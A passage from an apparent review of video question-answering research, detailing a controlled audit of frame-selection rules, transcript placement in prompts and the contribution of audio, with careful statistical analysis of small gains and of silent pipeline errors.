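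The models also depended on some inputs much more than others. In the tests with AI-generated recordings, average accuracy was 90.0% with nothing replaced. It fell to 89.3% when the sound was replaced, 83.9% when the video was replaced and 70.5% when the description was replaced. This order fits the earlier experiments in which models followed text or pictures over sound. People could identify the subject about equally well from each input, but the descriptions may still have given the models more useful information.

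OMD-Bench also makes its conflicts unusually obvious by changing an entire input. A faulty transcript usually matches the video on most points but contains a wrong name or number, so a model that detects a dog in place of a guitar may still miss such an error.

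## A controlled audit of transcripts and frame selection

Published systems for answering questions about long videos tend to differ in several ways at once, including the language model, number of frames, prompt and grading, so it is hard to tell which difference made one system beat another. In November 2026, Lin, whose result on invented transcripts of surveillance footage came up earlier, released VideoRouteAudit, a test framework to separate these effects. It fixes the questions, number of frames, basic prompt and grading, and changes one choice at a time: which frames the model receives, whether it also receives text from the video, or which model answers.

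The main experiment used all 900 questions about long videos in Video-MME, three for each of 300 videos. The answering model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received eight frames per video.

### Comparing two methods on the same questions

Lin tested every method on the same questions, so the results can be compared question by question. With frames chosen by the cascade, Lin's own selection system, the model correctly answered 94 questions that it got wrong with uniform sampling, but it got 83 wrong that it had answered correctly with uniform sampling. The other 723 questions had the same result both times, so they don't help show which frames were better. The cascade's net gain was 11 questions, or 1.2 percentage points.

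McNemar's test estimates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 94 to 83. If the two sets of frames were equally good, each of the 177 questions on which the results differed would be equally likely to favor either set, and such a split would occur about 45% of the time (p = 0.45). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this figure is below 5%.

To calculate a confidence interval, a range of plausible sizes for the gain, Lin's software drew 900 questions at random from the original 900, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain. It repeated this until it had 10,000 results, and the middle 95% ran from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.1.

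A result that isn't significant does not show that two methods are equally good, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. Researchers can instead choose a margin and test whether the difference is smaller than that. The usual procedure, described in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, uses one test to rule out a gain larger than the margin and another to rule out a loss that large. If both succeed, the methods are equivalent within that margin.

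Lin set the equivalence margin at 5 points because published gains from frame selection are mostly between 1 and 5. With this margin, a method can count as equivalent to uniform sampling and still be 3 points better.

Lin treats the comparisons of selection rules on all 900 questions and one comparison of two answering models as confirmatory. Most of the other results are exploratory, including all those on where to put a transcript in the prompt. Lin tried many variations, some prompted by earlier results, and did not adjust the p-values for the number of comparisons, so some exploratory effects may be due to chance.

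### Chosen frames against evenly spaced ones

Besides the cascade, Lin tested rules from three published methods: AKS, KeyScore and VideoTree. The rules all favour frames that match the question and differ mainly in how they spread the frames over the video.

| Frames | Accuracy | Gain over uniform, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 46.2% | – | – |
| AKS rule | 48.1% | 1.9 | −1.2 to 5.0 |
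| VideoTree rule | 47.8% | 1.6 | −1.6 to 4.8 |
| Cascade | 47.4% | 1.2 | −1.7 to 4.1 |
| KeyScore rule | 47.1% | 0.9 | −2.2 to 4.0 |

None of the gains is significant. All four rules are equivalent to uniform sampling within 5 points but none within 3, so the experiment rules out large gains but not gains of a few points. The three published rules also took about 22 seconds per question, compared with about 10 for uniform sampling.

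All four rules did slightly better than uniform sampling, but on 500 questions from EgoSchema, a set of first-person videos, all four did worse, by 0.2 to 4.0 points. When Lin tried the cascade with a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on the 900 Video-MME questions, it scored 0.7 points below uniform sampling.

Lin offers two explanations for the lack of benefit. Eight evenly spaced frames may already show enough to answer most of the questions the model can answer, or the model may fail to use better frames. The KFS-Bench results count against the second explanation, since frames from the necessary scenes raised a similar-sized model's accuracy on Video-MME by almost 20 points. The selection rules may not find such frames.

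In *ProbFaS*, Zhang, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this problem. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B one frame at a time from Video-MME videos and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They compared these probabilities with the relevance scores that selection methods use. For a typical question, the rank correlation was at most 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For more than 40% of the questions it was negative, meaning that frames with higher relevance scores tended to be less useful.

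Asking the answering model whether a frame would help worked better than scoring frames for relevance. The model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly with the frame it rated highest, compared with 54.4% with the best relevance-scoring method and 42.4% with no frame. ProbFaS asks the model this question for 64 frames per video and uses the replies to correct the relevance scores of the other frames.

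### Rebuilt rules and released software

Lin re-implemented the three published selection rules and did not test the complete systems. The VideoTree version leaves out the captions and the language model that guides the original's search. AKS needed a larger change because its released code splits a video into as many as 32 parts and divides the frames among them, so with only eight frames each part's share rounds down to zero. The code returned no frames for any of the 100 videos Lin ran it on. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that AKS returns empty selections when set to select fewer than 32 frames. Lin's version takes the highest-scoring frame from each of 32 stretches of the video and keeps the top eight.

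The cascade is also a weak test of what selection can do. Four of its eight frames are always evenly spaced, so it chooses only the other four. Some of its candidates come from peaks in sound and movement, but the software measured movement only in the first 4,096 frames, which cover less than three minutes of a typical video. The software then discarded the candidates that differed least from the one before, which could remove frames showing a slide or a motionless speaker.

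Zhang and colleagues provide a useful check because they ran published selection methods using the methods' released code. On the same 900 questions with eight frames, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 49.7% with uniform sampling, 50.0% to 54.1% with thirteen other selection methods, and 54.9% with ProbFaS. LENS scored highest of the thirteen, but it can put four frames into one image, which shows the model more of the video. The other twelve gained 0.3 to 3.1 points. These results agree well with Lin's, but all thirteen methods beat uniform sampling, which makes it more likely that selection has a small real benefit.

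The benefit was much larger on LongVideoBench videos of 15 to 60 minutes. Again with eight frames, the same thirteen methods beat uniform sampling by 2.0 to 10.5 points, and ProbFaS beat it by 14.2. As in the FOCUS experiments, selection helped less on Video-MME, where more questions are about the whole video. Lin's main result should therefore not be applied to searches for a single event.

A trained selector may also do better than the rules Lin tested. In *From Label Priors to Task Evidence*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose frames that make a language model more likely to answer correctly. With Lin's answering model and eight frames, they report 52.9% on long Video-MME videos, against 45.7% for uniform sampling. This 7.2-point gain is larger than any Lin found plausible for the four rules. Unlike the cascade and the three published rules, though, the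 network was trained on questions with known answers.

A larger answering model probably wouldn't change the results much. KFS-Bench (Li et al.) found that frame selection helped Qwen2.5-VL-32B nearly as much as it helped the 7B version.

### What 200 questions can show

Lin developed the cascade on the first 200 of the 900 questions, where it beat uniform sampling by 3.5 points. On all 900, the gain was 1.2 points. Adding a transcript to the cascade's frames raised the gain over uniform sampling to 6.5 points on the first 200 questions and 1.7 on all 900.

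To see whether those 200 questions were unusual, Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 from the 900 results and recalculated the cascade's gain for each. The effect reversed direction in 35.8% of the sets. The middle 95% of the results ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 6.5, so the original result of 3.5 points was not unusual.

The 35.8% applies to an effect of about one point. A method with a true gain of 10 points would almost never appear to lose on 200 questions. However, the random sets all came from the same 900 questions, so they resemble one another more than sets of 200 new questions would. The simulation therefore slightly understates how much results from small tests can vary.

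The smallest gain that a test can reliably detect depends on the number of questions, n, and on the share of questions, d, that only one of the two methods answers correctly:

Minimum detectable gain (in points) = 280 × √(d/n)

"Reliably" here means with an 80% chance of reaching significance. When the cascade was compared with uniform sampling, the rate of disagreement, d, was 0.185 on the first 200 questions, so the test could reliably detect only gains of 8.5 points or more. With all 900 questions, it could reliably detect gains of 4.1 points or more. At the same rate of disagreement, reliably detecting a 2-point gain would take about 3,900 questions, more than the 2,700 in all of Video-MME.

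This is a reason for caution about differences of a few points on tests with only a few hundred questions, such as SCEVAL, which has 273. A small test can still reveal a large effect, or a smaller one if the two methods rarely disagree.

A weak baseline can also make a result misleading. With a budget of one frame, the cascade beat uniform sampling by 10.0 points on the first 200 questions (p = 0.009), but by only 2.7 points on all 900. Lin's version of uniform sampling always includes the video's first frame, so with a budget of one the model received only that frame, which was often a title card or a black screen. Taking the middle frame instead scored 42.1%, compared with 37.0% for the first frame and 39.7% for the cascade.

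### Where the transcript goes in the prompt

For the transcript experiments, Lin used Whisper tiny.en, the smallest English-only version of Whisper. The software added the speech within four seconds of each chosen frame, plus up to 400 characters from the full transcript. This came to about 1,340 characters on average, or roughly 250 words. Half an hour of continuous speech would contain several thousand words.

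In the original design, this text came at the end of the prompt, after the question, the answer options and the instruction to reply with one letter. Lin later tried other positions with the same text and evenly spaced frames.

| Position of the transcript | Accuracy on 900 questions | Gain, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transcript | 46.2% | – | – |
| Before the question | 50.7% | 4.4 | 0.002 |
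| Between the question and the options | 47.2% | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Between the options and the instruction | 48.1% | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| After the instruction | 47.8% | 1.6 | 0.15 |

The only significant gain came from placing the transcript before the question, which corrected 100 wrong answers and made 60 right ones wrong. The choice of frames made no difference to this result, since the cascade's frames scored 50.2% when the transcript came first.

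These findings are exploratory. The gain from placing the transcript first remains significant after a standard correction for testing four positions, but the difference between first and last place (p = 0.04) does not. The evidence is stronger for a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, where the transcript added 7.2 points when it came first and 1.8 when it came last (p = 0.0002 for the difference).

The reason the position matters is unclear. Moving the text to just before the instruction hardly helped, which suggests that the model was not losing track of the instruction because a long block of text followed it. Nearly all the replies also began with an option letter, so the model was following the required format. Both models come from the same family, and models from other developers may respond differently.

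The 4.4 points are a poor estimate of how much transcripts help. In the study of video representations described at the start, adding a transcript raised a much larger Qwen model's score on these long videos by 12.6 points. That study used a far better version of Whisper, and its model wasn't limited to the speech near eight frames.

Other ways of supplying the text have had different effects. *Ground, Cover, and Refine* (2026) reports that adding subtitles to the prompt lowered accuracy on Video-MME by 0.4 to 0.7 points, and that writing each subtitle onto the matching frame worked better.

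Lin also had a small language model decide for each question whether to add text. This scored 48.4% on all 900 questions, 0.6 points more than always adding a transcript at the end. That difference could easily be chance. The small model's instructions included results from the first 200 questions, so the comparison is also slightly unfair.

### Fights and silent cameras

Transcripts did much more harm on two video datasets used to test violence and crime detection. Lin took 200 clips from each. Half the XD-Violence clips showed fighting and half showed ordinary scenes, and the model had to say whether there was violent activity. Half the clips from UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage, showed a crime, accident or other dangerous event, and the model had to say whether anything unusual, dangerous or criminal was happening.

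The frames in this comparison came from the cascade, and only the transcript changed.

| Footage | No transcript | Transcript after the question | Transcript before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| XD-Violence | 91.0% | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| UCF-Crime | 85.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

On XD-Violence, placing the transcript last reduced accuracy only on the violent clips. The model recognised 62 of the 100 fights, down from 83, while its score on ordinary scenes rose from 99 to 100. In Lin's interpretation, the model took the speech as a sign of an ordinary scene. The drop disappeared when the same text came before the question.

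On UCF-Crime, moving the transcript did not help. The footage is silent, but 160 of the 200 transcripts contained an invented "thank you for watching" at least three times. With a transcript in either position, the model missed the dangerous event in 55 of the 100 clips by answering "no", compared with 28 without a transcript.

The two sets differ in more than whether their transcripts were good or bad. In 126 of the 200 XD-Violence transcripts, fewer than a fifth of the words were distinct, so most of the text was repetition, but only nine of them contained the repeated "thank you for watching". That phrase may be a stronger hint that nothing is wrong, but Lin did not test which words caused the harm.

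The results are exploratory, but the losses of 10 and 13 points are too large to plausibly be due to chance. On UCF-Crime, adding the transcript at the end corrected one answer and made 27 correct answers wrong. The experiment shows the effect of adding unfiltered output from a very small ASR model. Lin did not first run a speech detector, which would probably have left most of the silent clips with no transcript.

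Real speech can also mislead a model. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) includes 620 clips in which the words tend to suggest the wrong label. Three models labelled 61% to 69% of these clips correctly from the muted video, but only 13% to 22% when they also received the transcript.

### Transcripts that never reached the model

Lin's first results for these two sets were quite different. The cascade with transcripts beat uniform sampling by 4.0 points on XD-Violence and 3.5 on UCF-Crime. Across both sets and the first 200 Video-MME questions, the average gain was 4.7 points (p = 0.0017).

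The model had received no transcripts for the violence and crime clips. Nobody had run Whisper on them, and when the software found no transcript for a video, it gave no warning and continued. The runs labelled as having transcripts gave the same result as the plain cascade on all 400 questions. Any gain on those clips came from the choice of frames.

Another problem was that the average included the 200 Video-MME questions Lin had used to develop the cascade. When the remaining 700 Video-MME questions replaced them, the gain fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.24). When Lin made transcripts for the violence and crime clips and repeated the original comparison, the 4.7-point gain became a loss of 3.0 points.

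A similar error affected the check on a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B. With the same candidate frames in both runs, adding a transcript at the end of the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The first comparison had suggested a gain of 3.2 points, but someone had installed a missing program that detects shot changes between the two runs, so the run with the transcript chose its frames from 198 candidates instead of 132.

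Neither error was visible in the accuracy figures. Lin's software now warns when a tool fails and records how many questions received text. Lin has also released every answer, so other researchers can recalculate the statistics.

### An audio gain that remained without the audio

The largest improvement in the audit came from changing the model that answered the questions. Lin compared two models on MUSIC-AVQA's 9,129 questions about videos of musical performances. Qwen2-VL-7B, which received no sound, scored 66.1%, while VideoLLaMA2, which received both sound and pictures, scored 81.2%. On questions about the order of events, such as which instrument plays first, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 70.9%.

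This gain of 15.1 points may not be due to the sound, because VideoLLaMA2 also did 27.3 points better on questions about where things are in the picture, which don't require sound. Its training data had included about 35,000 examples from MUSIC-AVQA, so it was well trained on this kind of question.

To isolate the effect of the sound, Lin reran VideoLLaMA2 on about 200 questions of each type, first with silence in place of the soundtrack and then with the soundtrack of another video. The scores below are weighted to match the mix of questions in the full set.

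| Model and sound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no sound | 67.0% |
| VideoLLaMA2, wrong soundtrack | 77.5% |
| VideoLLaMA2, silence | 80.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2, correct soundtrack | 82.1% |

The share of the gain that remained without sound is:

(80.9 − 67.0) / (82.1 − 67.0) = 92%

The correct soundtrack raised VideoLLaMA2's score by only 1.3 points compared with silence, and even this benefit is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 2.6. Most of the gain came from switching models.

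However, the wrong soundtrack lowered VideoLLaMA2's score by 3.4 points compared with silence, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even then, the model kept 69% of its lead over Qwen2-VL. So sound can mislead the model on some questions, but the right sound seldom supplies an answer the model could not get from the pictures or its training.

The comparison of the two models on the full set is confirmatory, while the soundtrack tests were a follow-up on a smaller set and used only one audio-visual model, on a benchmark it had trained for. *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) reports that models can answer many questions in widely used video benchmarks from the pictures alone, and that sound clearly helps on tasks that depend on it. When Pipal and colleagues removed the soundtrack from hateful videos and kept the frames the same, the F1 scores of all six of their models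 fell by 10 to 21 points. On questions about what people say in news videos, removing the soundtrack lowered one model's score by 7 points and two others' by 1 point or less.
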